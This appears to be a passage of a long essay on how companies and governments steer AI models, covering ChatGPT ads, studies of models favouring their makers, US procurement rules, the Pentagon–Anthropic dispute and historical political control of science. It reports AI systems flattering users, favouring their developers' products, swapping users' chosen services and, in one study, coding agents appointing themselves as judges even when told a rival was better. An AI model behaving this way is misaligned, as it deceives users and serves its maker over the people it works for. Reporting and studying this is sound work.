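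Researchers could check part of OpenAI's promise. Users on the free plan can turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, so a researcher could ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads. A difference in the answers would be suspicious, but finding none wouldn't rule out a commercial slant that OpenAI had trained into the model both groups use.

Not every company has chosen this business model. Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT* contrasts it with that of Anthropic, which was keeping Claude ad-free when OpenAI began its test.

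### Models that favour their makers

Companies also have an interest in how their models describe them. Several research groups have tested models for favouritism towards their developers, and the results suggest that it has more than one cause.

For *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight models. In the basic test, they gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and asked it to put one next to each word in a list of good and bad words. A score of 50% meant no preference. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o favoured itself over Gemini on 98% of the words.

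The preference almost disappeared, at 53%, when the researchers used GPT-4o through the API, which lets programmers access a model directly. This was probably because the website's system prompt named the model and the API supplied no such prompt. When the researchers told the API version that it was ChatGPT, its score rose to 94%, but when they told it that it was Gemini, it favoured GPT on only 0.2% of the words.

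The preference extended to companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google on 98% of the words when told it was ChatGPT, and on 10% when told it was a competitor. Models told they were Kingo, an invented model, even preferred its invented maker, Ramp AI. Chief executives were a partial exception. GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman whichever identity it was given, perhaps because of what people had written about the two men.

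Lehr and colleagues then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job candidates, security software and medical chatbots that were linked in some way to a particular model. In 20 of 24 tests, the ratings favoured the option linked to the identity the model had been given. The gaps were often under a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but models use little of such a scale, and the responses favoured the linked option 65.6% of the time. Telling the models to be neutral hardly helped. These models are now old, but the experiments are useful because they changed only one line of text. They suggest that models generally favour whatever they take themselves to be, and that any company triggers this bias when it names its model in the system prompt.

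Favouritism in computer code is more valuable commercially, because a program built on one company's services is expensive to move. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 kinds of programming task that several companies' services could handle, such as storing files or translating text. A model might choose a provider's services because they are popular, even if it has no link to that provider. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) had already found that models favour certain providers, such as Google, and sometimes swap a user's chosen service for a preferred one. Catal and colleagues therefore compared ten models linked to a provider with three that had no such link. For example, if a Google model chose Google's services 50% of the time and the unlinked models did so 35% of the time, the Google model's bias would be 15 percentage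 points.

Six of the ten linked models showed a significant bias when writing single pieces of code. It was largest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 18.8 points, followed by Amazon's Nova Pro at 12.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini at 7.9. When Gemini 2.5 Flash worked as an agent and wrote ten-file projects, its bias rose to 39.2 points. If its first file used a Google service, Google services made up 90.3% of the choices in later files that had no technical need for them. Showing the models a list of alternatives reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others.

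Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, found a much smaller effect when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked AI products. On average, the models placed their own companies' products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark scores justified. OpenAI's models promoted themselves most. Benchmarks imperfectly measure which product suits a user, so a gap this small deserves some caution.

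Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* comes closest to identifying a company's own contribution. It tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3. In one study, the agents graded 25 pieces of code with labels that randomly credited Claude, Codex, a human or nobody. Neither agent meaningfully favoured code credited to itself. Claude graded code credited to either agent about equally, Codex graded code credited to itself slightly higher, and both preferred code labelled as human-written.

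The results were very different when the agents had to choose an AI model for a program. Claude used Anthropic's software kit more than 80% of the time, and Codex almost always used OpenAI's. When asked to appoint an AI judge for matters such as contract disputes or election certification, both nearly always chose themselves when given a free choice. Codex usually changed its choice when told that a rival was better, but Claude didn't. The researchers then ran the same Claude model through the API, without Claude Code.

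| What Claude Opus 4.6 did | In Claude Code | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Used Anthropic's software kit | Over 80% | 22% |
| Used it when told OpenAI's was better | 88% | 16% |
| Appointed itself judge when told a rival was better | 92% | 7% |

Claude Code includes a description of when the agent should use a set of instructions for Anthropic's kit. In its recorded reasoning, Claude cited that description as a reason to choose Anthropic. But the description only covers when the instructions apply, not whether to prefer them, so Anthropic may just have wanted its kit to work properly.

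None of these studies shows that a company intended the bias, and Catal and colleagues warn against reading theirs that way. A model could favour its company's services because its training text included a lot of the company's documentation, because staff used familiar products in their example answers, or because someone rewarded the model for making sales. All three would produce the same code. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a slight bias against Google on single pieces of code, while Gemini 2.5 Flash strongly favoured it, which doesn't look like a company-wide policy. The companies' own coding programs can't explain these results either, since Catal and colleagues ran the agents mainly in an independent one.

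Proving that a company intended a bias in its model would require the instructions given to raters, reward signals or internal messages. Intent matters less once the company knows about the bias. If the company leaves it in place because that sells more services, users are no better off than if the company had planned it.

### What holds companies back

Customers can leave if they dislike a model's answers, and businesses in particular seem willing to pay for neutral ones, which may be why xAI sold them a version of Grok without its political instructions. But customers may like a model's flaws at first. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering model, and OpenAI withdrew it only after a wider release. Customers also won't leave over a bias they don't notice, as when a coding agent favours one company's services and the developer never reads the code.

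Rivals limit how far a company can favour itself. In October 2026 Musk said that Grok Bot would use Midjourney, Suno and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wherever they were likely to give the best result (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Musk had created Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning, so the need for a competitive product seems to have outweighed his distaste for other companies' models.

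Companies correct their models quickly when their reputation suffers, but the corrections don't always last. After the posts about Hitler, Turkey blocked some access to Grok, Poland planned a complaint to the European Commission, and xAI suspended the chatbot's replies. A week later, on 15 July, xAI restored a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers. A controlling owner can tolerate bad publicity that a board answering to many shareholders might not accept.

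Staff often see problems first, but managers can overrule them, as OpenAI's did with its testers. In a lawsuit against Musk and his companies over sexual images of real children, New Mexico alleges that staff warnings about Grok went unheeded, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). This allegation concerns safety rather than political views.

Published rules make steering easier to see. OpenAI's specification didn't prevent the flattery, but critics could use it to judge the company by a standard it had set for itself. xAI's published prompts were more useful, because journalists could find the July instructions in them and test their effects. The prompts still didn't show why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions, since they contained no instruction to do so.

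### What public funding would change

Advertising is the easiest of these pressures to remove, since a law could ban public labs from selling ads. Most of the incentive to promote the lab's own cloud services would also disappear, unless the lab were run by a contractor that sells them.

Public funding would also remove private owners, but a minister with direct control of a public lab could edit its model's system prompt as easily as xAI edited Grok's. The model might also defer to the minister without being told to, as Grok 4 did to Musk. The experiments with Kingo and Ramp AI suggest that a model told it belongs to a ministry would tend to speak well of the ministry, even if the ministry's staff didn't intend it to.

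A public lab would probably still face pressure to win users' approval, though less than a company does. It earns nothing from longer conversations, but its head has to defend a budget every year, and usage figures and satisfaction scores are convenient evidence that the public is getting something for its money. If the staff trained the model to raise those scores, they would risk making it flatter users, as OpenAI did. They might also correct the problem more slowly if people had to use the chatbot to reach a public service. To avoid this, a public lab would have to limit how much approval counts in training, and its funders would have to judge it on something other than popularity.

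## Can governments steer the models of private companies?

Nighohossian and Thierer oppose public labs because they expect politicians to control them. This favors companies only if politicians find companies much harder to control. Since 2025 the Trump administration has used purchasing rules to discourage models it considers left-wing. It also tried to cut the AI company Anthropic off from federal agencies and military contractors after Anthropic refused a contract term. China goes further and regulates what any chatbot offered to its public may say, but the American cases are a better test of private ownership because American companies can appeal to independent courts.

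### Buying only "unbiased" models

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order Trump signed on 23 July 2025, limits federal agencies to language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars it from slanting its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can easily find out about them.

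Trump's stated reason is that hidden agendas make answers less accurate. His examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, and a chatbot that told a user not to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. He accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate the models companies sell to the public, but argues it has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

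Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, set out the details that December in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. If the use requires more detail, as a public chatbot might, they can also ask for information such as system prompts, filters, the results of bias tests, training decisions that affect accuracy, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where they can. Contracts must let an agency cancel if the vendor refuses to correct a breach, and under Trump's order the vendor pays for removing the model.

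The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it there too. It also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration, and agencies only have to check free open-source models before using them. If an agency builds its own model, Vought expects it to document the training and testing, and lets it decide whether the other requirements apply. The memo lapses after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

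Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* notes that "woke" appears in the memo only in the title of Trump's order, although Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI. Vought also left out "such as DEI" when he restated the neutrality principle. This makes the rule fairer, since either party could accept it while the other is in office. But the order still names one side's ideas as the problem, and the administration's officials judge whether a model complies.

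Critics disagree about whether the policy is too strong or too weak. Government Executive's *White House instructs agencies to stop using 'biased' AI* reports that experts worry that rejecting models whose answers conflict with the administration's policies could harm free speech. Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Both criticisms could be right, because even if officials rarely enforce a vague rule, companies may become cautious, and officials can still use it against a company they dislike.

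Such a rule may affect people outside the government, depending on how companies comply. The cheapest way is to write a separate system prompt for federal customers, which doesn't change the model for anyone else. But a system prompt can't reliably remove a slant that comes from training, and xAI's edits to Grok moved some answers in the opposite direction from the rest. If officials wanted a deeper change, a company would have to train a separate government model, change the model it sells to everyone, or give up the contracts.

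Suppose, using invented numbers, that federal contracts are worth $200 million to a company, a separate model for the government would cost $80 million, and changing the shared model would lose the company $30 million from other customers. The company would change the shared model, and people who had never dealt with the government would get different answers. If the change would lose it $100 million from other customers, it would build the separate model instead. But customers who don't notice a slant won't leave over it, so changing the model for everyone may often be cheaper.

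### Did companies change their models?

There is no direct public evidence that any vendor changed a model because of the order. The best available clue is a set of recent Washington Post tests cited in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026). Only two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, gave neutral answers to policy questions at least half the time. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 leaned left in the vast majority of its answers.

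If OpenAI had been eager to satisfy the order, its model would probably have done better in the tests nearly a year later. The tests can't rule out an effect on Google's and Anthropic's models, though, because a single round doesn't show whether a model has changed. Both companies also had commercial reasons to make their models neutral.

Frazier and Reddie complain that agencies have no agreed way to weigh such results or to decide when a slant should disqualify a model. They propose measuring how closely a model's reasoning matches the public's. A panel chosen by lot would study the facts and competing arguments in a hypothetical case, such as a legal dispute or whether to go to war, then give its decision and reasons. Models would get the same material, and agencies would strongly prefer those whose decisions and reasons came closest to the panel's.

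A president can't pack a panel chosen by lot, but someone has to write the cases and select the facts. Frazier and Reddie would give that job to committees under a new federal commission. They would limit each party to a bare majority of the commission's seats, stagger its members' six-year terms, and allow dismissal only for cause. They admit that on technical subjects a panel may just follow whichever expert is most persuasive.

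They also concede that their measure rewards similarity to the public even when the public is mistaken, and that companies might train their models to agree with it. They would instead test whether a model can represent each side fairly on subjects such as abortion, where there is no single public view. That seems a better test for most political questions, and it would be harder for an administration to exploit. Their plan would still steer models, but outsiders could see how it worked and dispute the results.

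### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how the dispute between the two sides developed.

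That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

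On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or interfere with government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Ackerman had wanted to use the same law to take AI companies away from their owners.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are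 very close here."

The Pentagon had a serious argument. Hegseth said that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should decide how the armed forces operate, and no army wants to find out during an operation that its software won't perform a task. Michael's worry grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports that Anthropic gave the court linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

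A customer with these worries could have bought from someone else. Telling other companies not to deal with Anthropic was a much stronger measure, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

### Two courts and two laws

The two designations rested on different laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | California, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
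| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "subvert" a system | Sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin also thought the government hadn't acted as if it really feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, Michael had kept negotiating, and officials later discussed how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Lin struck down the first designation and the wider bans, but left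 the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

By then the government had conceded that Anthropic can't access Claude once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin's order adds that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, so Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military used the model.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas considered how Anthropic makes Claude as well as the installed model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, the company's name for its model specification, and some of the resulting restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. The Pentagon can't rely on a model that never changes, so it will need new versions, and Anthropic's training shapes each one. Katsas held that this was enough to count as manipulating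 a product, whatever the motive, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

Katsas also rejected the free speech claim. In his timeline, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree to Contract Terms* (2026), Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it more work, and the Pentagon acted only when the negotiations collapsed.

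Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words around it in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion and deception, so it does not apply to a company that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

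Katsas is right that whoever trains a model has power over its future behaviour, and that a customer may not detect every change, but this is true of every developer. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Anthropic stood out only because the Pentagon no longer trusted it. The refusals are also weaker evidence than they seem. In one incident that the government cited in California, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

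The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude in certain ways and hadn't asked Anthropic to change Claude's political opinions. But the reasoning in the appeals ruling matters for a model's values. If training restrictions into a model can make its developer a security risk, an official can threaten any developer whose restrictions get in the way, even if the developer means well.

The ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,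 Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What a government lab could have done

Anthropic could refuse because Hegseth had no say in whether Amodei kept his job. If a Pentagon lab had built Claude, Hegseth could have ordered the lab to drop the restrictions and replaced its head if necessary. The staff could have objected or resigned, but there would have been no contract to negotiate and perhaps no public dispute.

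Anthropic could also sue. The head of a lab inside a government department can't normally sue the department over an instruction. Individual employees could sue if they lost their jobs for speaking out, but the Supreme Court lets the government restrict its employees' speech more than the public's. Courts sometimes apply the same weaker protection to contractors. Lin decided it didn't apply to Anthropic, because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract.

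Anthropic also feared losing business beyond its government contracts. If the full restrictions stood, it expected to lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. After the appeals ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using its products altogether. Anthropic could still sell Claude to everyone else, whereas a lab that depends on one department's budget might have had to close.

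Private ownership gave Anthropic real protection, but the protection was expensive, and a smaller company might have given in. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working on AI said the measures discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks.

Anthropic's refusal also did little to stop the Pentagon from getting what it wanted. Hegseth had told the company that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic. A government that wants a model without certain restrictions needs only one willing supplier, whereas a politician who wants to hide a scandal must, in Besley and Prat's theory, silence every outlet.

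A public lab could be better placed than a company to keep limits on how the government uses its models. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance bound the Pentagon only as long as the Pentagon accepted it as a contract term. If Congress wrote the same ban into the law setting up a public lab, a defense secretary couldn't negotiate it away, and the limit would come from elected representatives instead of a company. Congress would have to be willing to pass such a law, and someone would have to be able to enforce it in court.

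### Shares in AI companies

Buying part of a company would give a government a less confrontational way to influence it. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% levy on AI companies, payable to the government in shares, on the grounds that they had built their models from the public's collective culture. Trump unexpectedly showed interest in the general idea and said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", as Zuckerman (2026) recounts in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

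OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly floated a much smaller share, with leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund (Financial Times, cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). These were still proposals when Zuckerman wrote in late August. But state shareholdings were no longer unusual, because Trump's government had already taken significant holdings in the chipmakers Intel and GlobalFoundries, in US Steel, and in several mining and quantum computing companies.

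If the shares carry ordinary votes, a government's influence depends heavily on how many it holds. A government with 5% can question managers and vote at meetings but can't choose the board alone. With half the votes, it could block any board it disliked and would need very little support from other shareholders to install its own. The board appoints the chief executive, who appoints the people who write the model specification and the instructions for raters. This is a slow way to change a model, but outsiders would find it hard to trace a new training policy back to a vote for directors several years earlier. Shares without votes would give the public part of the profits without giving the government this way to change the model.

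Even a small government stake in a company could matter, because the government is also a customer and a regulator. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies like the idea of government stakes as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Schneier and Sanders similarly fear that a government would favour companies it part-owned. A company that relied on such favours would have more to lose by refusing a minister's request.

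Owning shares in an AI company might also restrain a government. If the US government had owned half of Anthropic in February 2026, Hegseth might have hesitated to ban military contractors from dealing with the company, because the ban would have reduced the value of the public's investment. But he might not have needed a ban, because the government could have pressed for directors who would accept the Pentagon's terms, and they would have had no reason to sue.

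## How have governments steered public science in the past?

Governments can direct much of the research they fund, and politicians of the left and the right have done so. Hegseth, by contrast, had to threaten Anthropic because he couldn't give it orders. Few public AI labs are old enough to show how ministers would treat one, so the best guide is how ministers have treated other public research.

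### Orders and appointments: Soviet genetics and physics

In the 1920s Soviet genetics had a strong international reputation. Its leading figure, Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds in about 50 countries to breed better crops. Then Stalin forced the peasants onto collective farms, harvests collapsed, and the Communist Party demanded quick results. Geneticists promised new crop varieties in four or five years, but Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist, promised them in two or three. He denied that genes existed and believed a plant could be "retrained" and pass the change on to its offspring.

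*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how the Soviet Communist Party gave Trofim Lysenko control of genetics. The geneticist Nikolai Vavilov lost the presidency of the national academy of agricultural sciences in 1935, and Lysenko got it in 1938. The state shot 12 of the academy's 52 members in those years. It arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison.

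Even so, biologists went on teaching genetics and criticising Lysenko until 1948. In October 1947 Lysenko asked Stalin to act against them, and within four days Stalin promised the Party's support. Stalin edited the speech that Lysenko gave to a special session of the academy the following summer. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Lysenko ended the argument by announcing that the Party's Central Committee had approved his speech. On 23 August the minister for higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine. They dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, and several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or were demoted. Officials also destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains.

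The ban lasted until 1964, when Lysenko's last protector, Nikita Khrushchev, fell from power. Lysenko's supporters kept many of their posts afterward, and the official who had chaired the 1948 session ran the academy until 1978. Some scientists had survived by mislabelling their work. Pavel Luk'ianenko, who had used genetics to breed a disease-resistant wheat, told the 1948 session that he had followed Lysenko's school.

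Soviet physics nearly suffered the same fate. Party philosophers had attacked relativity and quantum mechanics for years as "idealist", meaning contrary to Marxist materialism. Within months of Lysenko's victory, officials began preparing a conference for 600 invited physicists, according to Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics*. They cancelled it a few days before it was due to start in 1949.

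The usual explanation is that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic bomb project, warned its political chief, Lavrentii Beria, that the Soviet Union couldn't build a bomb without those theories. Holloway (2017), in *Science, Technology, and Modernity*, finds this plausible but says no document confirms it. The organisers had also quarrelled so badly that the conference might have been embarrassing. Better evidence comes from 1952, when leading nuclear scientists wrote to Beria that an article attacking quantum mechanics would harm the bomb project. Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argues that physicists used the bomb this way throughout the 1940s and 1950s and that it saved their science.

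Usefulness to the state can't fully explain why physics was safer, because the Soviet Union needed food at least as badly as it needed a bomb. About six million people died in the famine of 1932–33 and about two million in another after the war. But a failed bomb would have been obvious, while Lysenko could blame a poor harvest on saboteurs, and Holloway notes that officials hardly checked whether his methods worked. Those methods also let Stalin avoid admitting that collective farming had failed. Physics was probably safer because the state needed it and would soon find out if it was wrong.

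That protection covered physicists' competence much better than their values. Kojevnikov notes in *President of Stalin's Academy* (1996) that Soviet practice gave experts and politicians separate areas of authority. Physicists could use quantum mechanics, but this gave them no right to judge the Party. A 1957 report in Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017) shows that the security police used informers to record what Lev Landau, one of the country's greatest theorists, said in private about its leaders. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, got a chauffeured car and a country house, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Fusing Science and Civics*. He later campaigned against nuclear tests and for an open society. The authorities barred him from secret work in 1968 and banished him to the city of Gorky in 1980.

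The Soviet state did give physicists some leeway because they were useful. Landau kept his post even though informers reported on him. In 1955 he and several leaders of the nuclear and space programmes joined about 300 scientists in a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's control of biology, and Lysenko lost the academy's presidency soon afterwards. However, they signed the letter after Stalin's death, and it was about a scientific matter.

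A government that relied on a public AI lab would have a similar reason to protect its model's skill at programming or weapons design, since mistakes there would soon show. It would have no such reason to protect the model's answers about an election, unless a political slant also made the model worse at its other work. Even then, an official could put the slant in the public chatbot's system prompt and leave the military version alone.

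### Money: gun research and Australian grants

In 1996, with support from the National Rifle Association, Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, added a sentence to a spending bill. It barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, from using its injury prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also cut the agency's budget by exactly the amount it had been spending on gun injury research, as *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* recounts. President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, signed the bill.

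The agency treated Dickey's amendment as a ban on research, although it wasn't one, and almost entirely stopped its work on guns. By 2011 Congress had applied similar wording to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most American medical research. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* finds that publications on the subject fell for about ten years, starting around the turn of the century. Gun murders had also become less common during the 1990s, so the amendment may not explain the whole decline.

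President Barack Obama told the agencies in 2013 that they could study gun violence, but Congress didn't provide money for it until 2019. The CDC and the NIH awarded over $150 million between 2020 and 2022, according to *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*. That paper also describes lasting damage to the data on gun injuries, which had become too fragmented to be much use for national policy. The amendment was much less conspicuous than the US government's mass termination of research grants since 2025, and it held for over two decades.

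The Justice Department's research arm continued to fund gun research throughout. This second funder kept the field going, but it was interested in different questions. In *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) looked at studies that federal agencies had supported. Suicide was a subject of 57% of the studies funded by health agencies, but of only 7% of those funded by the Justice Department. A public lab with several funders could have the same weakness if only one of them cared about a particular value.

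Australian ministers used money more selectively. Until recently, expert reviewers at the Australian Research Council ranked applications, the council's head recommended the best, and the education minister could refuse any of them. In 2017 and 2018 Simon Birmingham, education minister in the conservative Coalition government, secretly refused 11 humanities grants worth A$4.2 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Australian minister ‘censored’ humanities research* (2018). This came out at a Senate hearing in October 2018, after Birmingham had moved to another post. One of the projects was called "Writing the struggle for Sioux and US modernity". Birmingham argued that most taxpayers would rather fund other research, according to The Conversation's *Simon Birmingham's intervention in research funding*.

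In 2021 the acting minister, Stuart Robert, refused six more grants. The Conversation's *As the Senate discusses research and ministerial vetoes* reports that all six were in the humanities, with subjects including China and climate action. Robert said they offered poor value for money and didn't serve the national interest, though the reviewers had already considered both. Two members of the council's expert panel resigned.

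Prior and Brennan, in *Australian Research Council Amendment (Review Response) Bill 2023*, list at least four ministers who intervened in research grants on at least six occasions. Some of these interventions may have been legitimate. In 2020 Dan Tehan referred 18 recommended projects to the security agencies and eventually rejected five. Protecting national security is a proper reason to refuse a grant, but the official review of the council couldn't always establish why ministers had intervened, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the reasons were security or politics.

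Paul Fletcher, a Coalition politician, defended the veto when a Labor government moved to take most grant decisions away from ministers. Fletcher (2024), in *Second Reading*, told parliament that ministers had refused only 32 grants since 2005. In 2021–22 they refused six out of nearly 600, or about 1%. He also argued that someone who answers to voters should decide how to spend their money. Both points are fair, and such figures are rare. But the count leaves out researchers who dropped a topic because they expected a veto. The refusals also fell mostly on the humanities, so a historian of gender faced a much higher risk than a chemist.

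### Publication: NASA and Canada

James Hansen ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, a climate laboratory in New York. On 6 December 2005 he told a scientific conference that continued warming could eventually raise sea levels by 25 metres. Two days later a producer for National Public Radio asked to interview him. NASA's headquarters press office, run by political appointees of President George W. Bush, offered Hansen's superiors instead. When the producer insisted on Hansen, the office refused. One press officer warned of "dire consequences" if Hansen did the interview.

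According to Grist, NASA changed its media policy after Hansen went to the national press. Fourteen senators then asked NASA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, to investigate. Its *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) found that NASA's press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science from autumn 2004 to early 2006. NASA's news releases about climate fell from 48 in 2004 to 12 in 2005, while its total releases fell only from 734 to 681. The press office also held back a release about air pollution until after the 2004 presidential election.

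Some of the edits were subtle. A scientist drafted a press release saying that the hole in the ozone layer was larger than in 2004 and the fifth largest on record. The published version said it was "smaller than in previous years", which was technically true of some years. Reporters then asked the scientist why the hole was shrinking. George Deutsch, a 24-year-old political appointee, returned a draft about melting Arctic ice with phrases such as "but this is not certain" and "it could grow back thicker" added after each scientific statement. The scientists got most of these phrases removed, but by then NASA had missed its deadline and put the story on a website that few journalists read.

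The investigators found no credible evidence that the White House or NASA's leaders had ordered any of this. The press chiefs blamed badly written drafts, and one career press officer agreed that scientists sometimes exaggerated. The investigators still thought political interference was the more likely explanation, but they had trouble proving it because the press chiefs gave most instructions orally. A manager at Goddard Space Flight Center, which oversaw Hansen's institute, emailed two of the press chiefs to confirm an order to monitor Hansen. Neither replied, and both later said they had never received the email, but investigators found it on one man's computer.

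The research itself continued. In a separate audit, none of 287 NASA authors had experienced suppression of their work or knew anyone who had. Spending at Hansen's institute rose from $7.5 million in 2003 to $11.8 million in 2006, and Hansen gave about 20 interviews in the three months around the dispute. The press office controlled only what NASA told the public, but its staff didn't have to edit every release because people began to soften or discourage releases themselves. Scientists toned down the Arctic draft before submitting it, and a Goddard press officer told another researcher that asking for a climate release was a "waste of time".

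In Canada the restrictions were official policy. In November 2007, under Stephen Harper's Conservative government, the environment department began requiring scientists to arrange all interviews through its communications staff, and other departments copied it. In June 2013 PIPSC, a union of government scientists, commissioned a survey, which it published as *The Big Chill* (2013). Of the 15,398 members invited, 4,069 took part. Of these, 90% said they couldn't speak freely to the media about their work, and 37% said that managers or press staff had stopped them from answering a question in the past five years. In addition, 24% said that someone had often or sometimes asked them to leave out or change technical information for non-scientific reasons.

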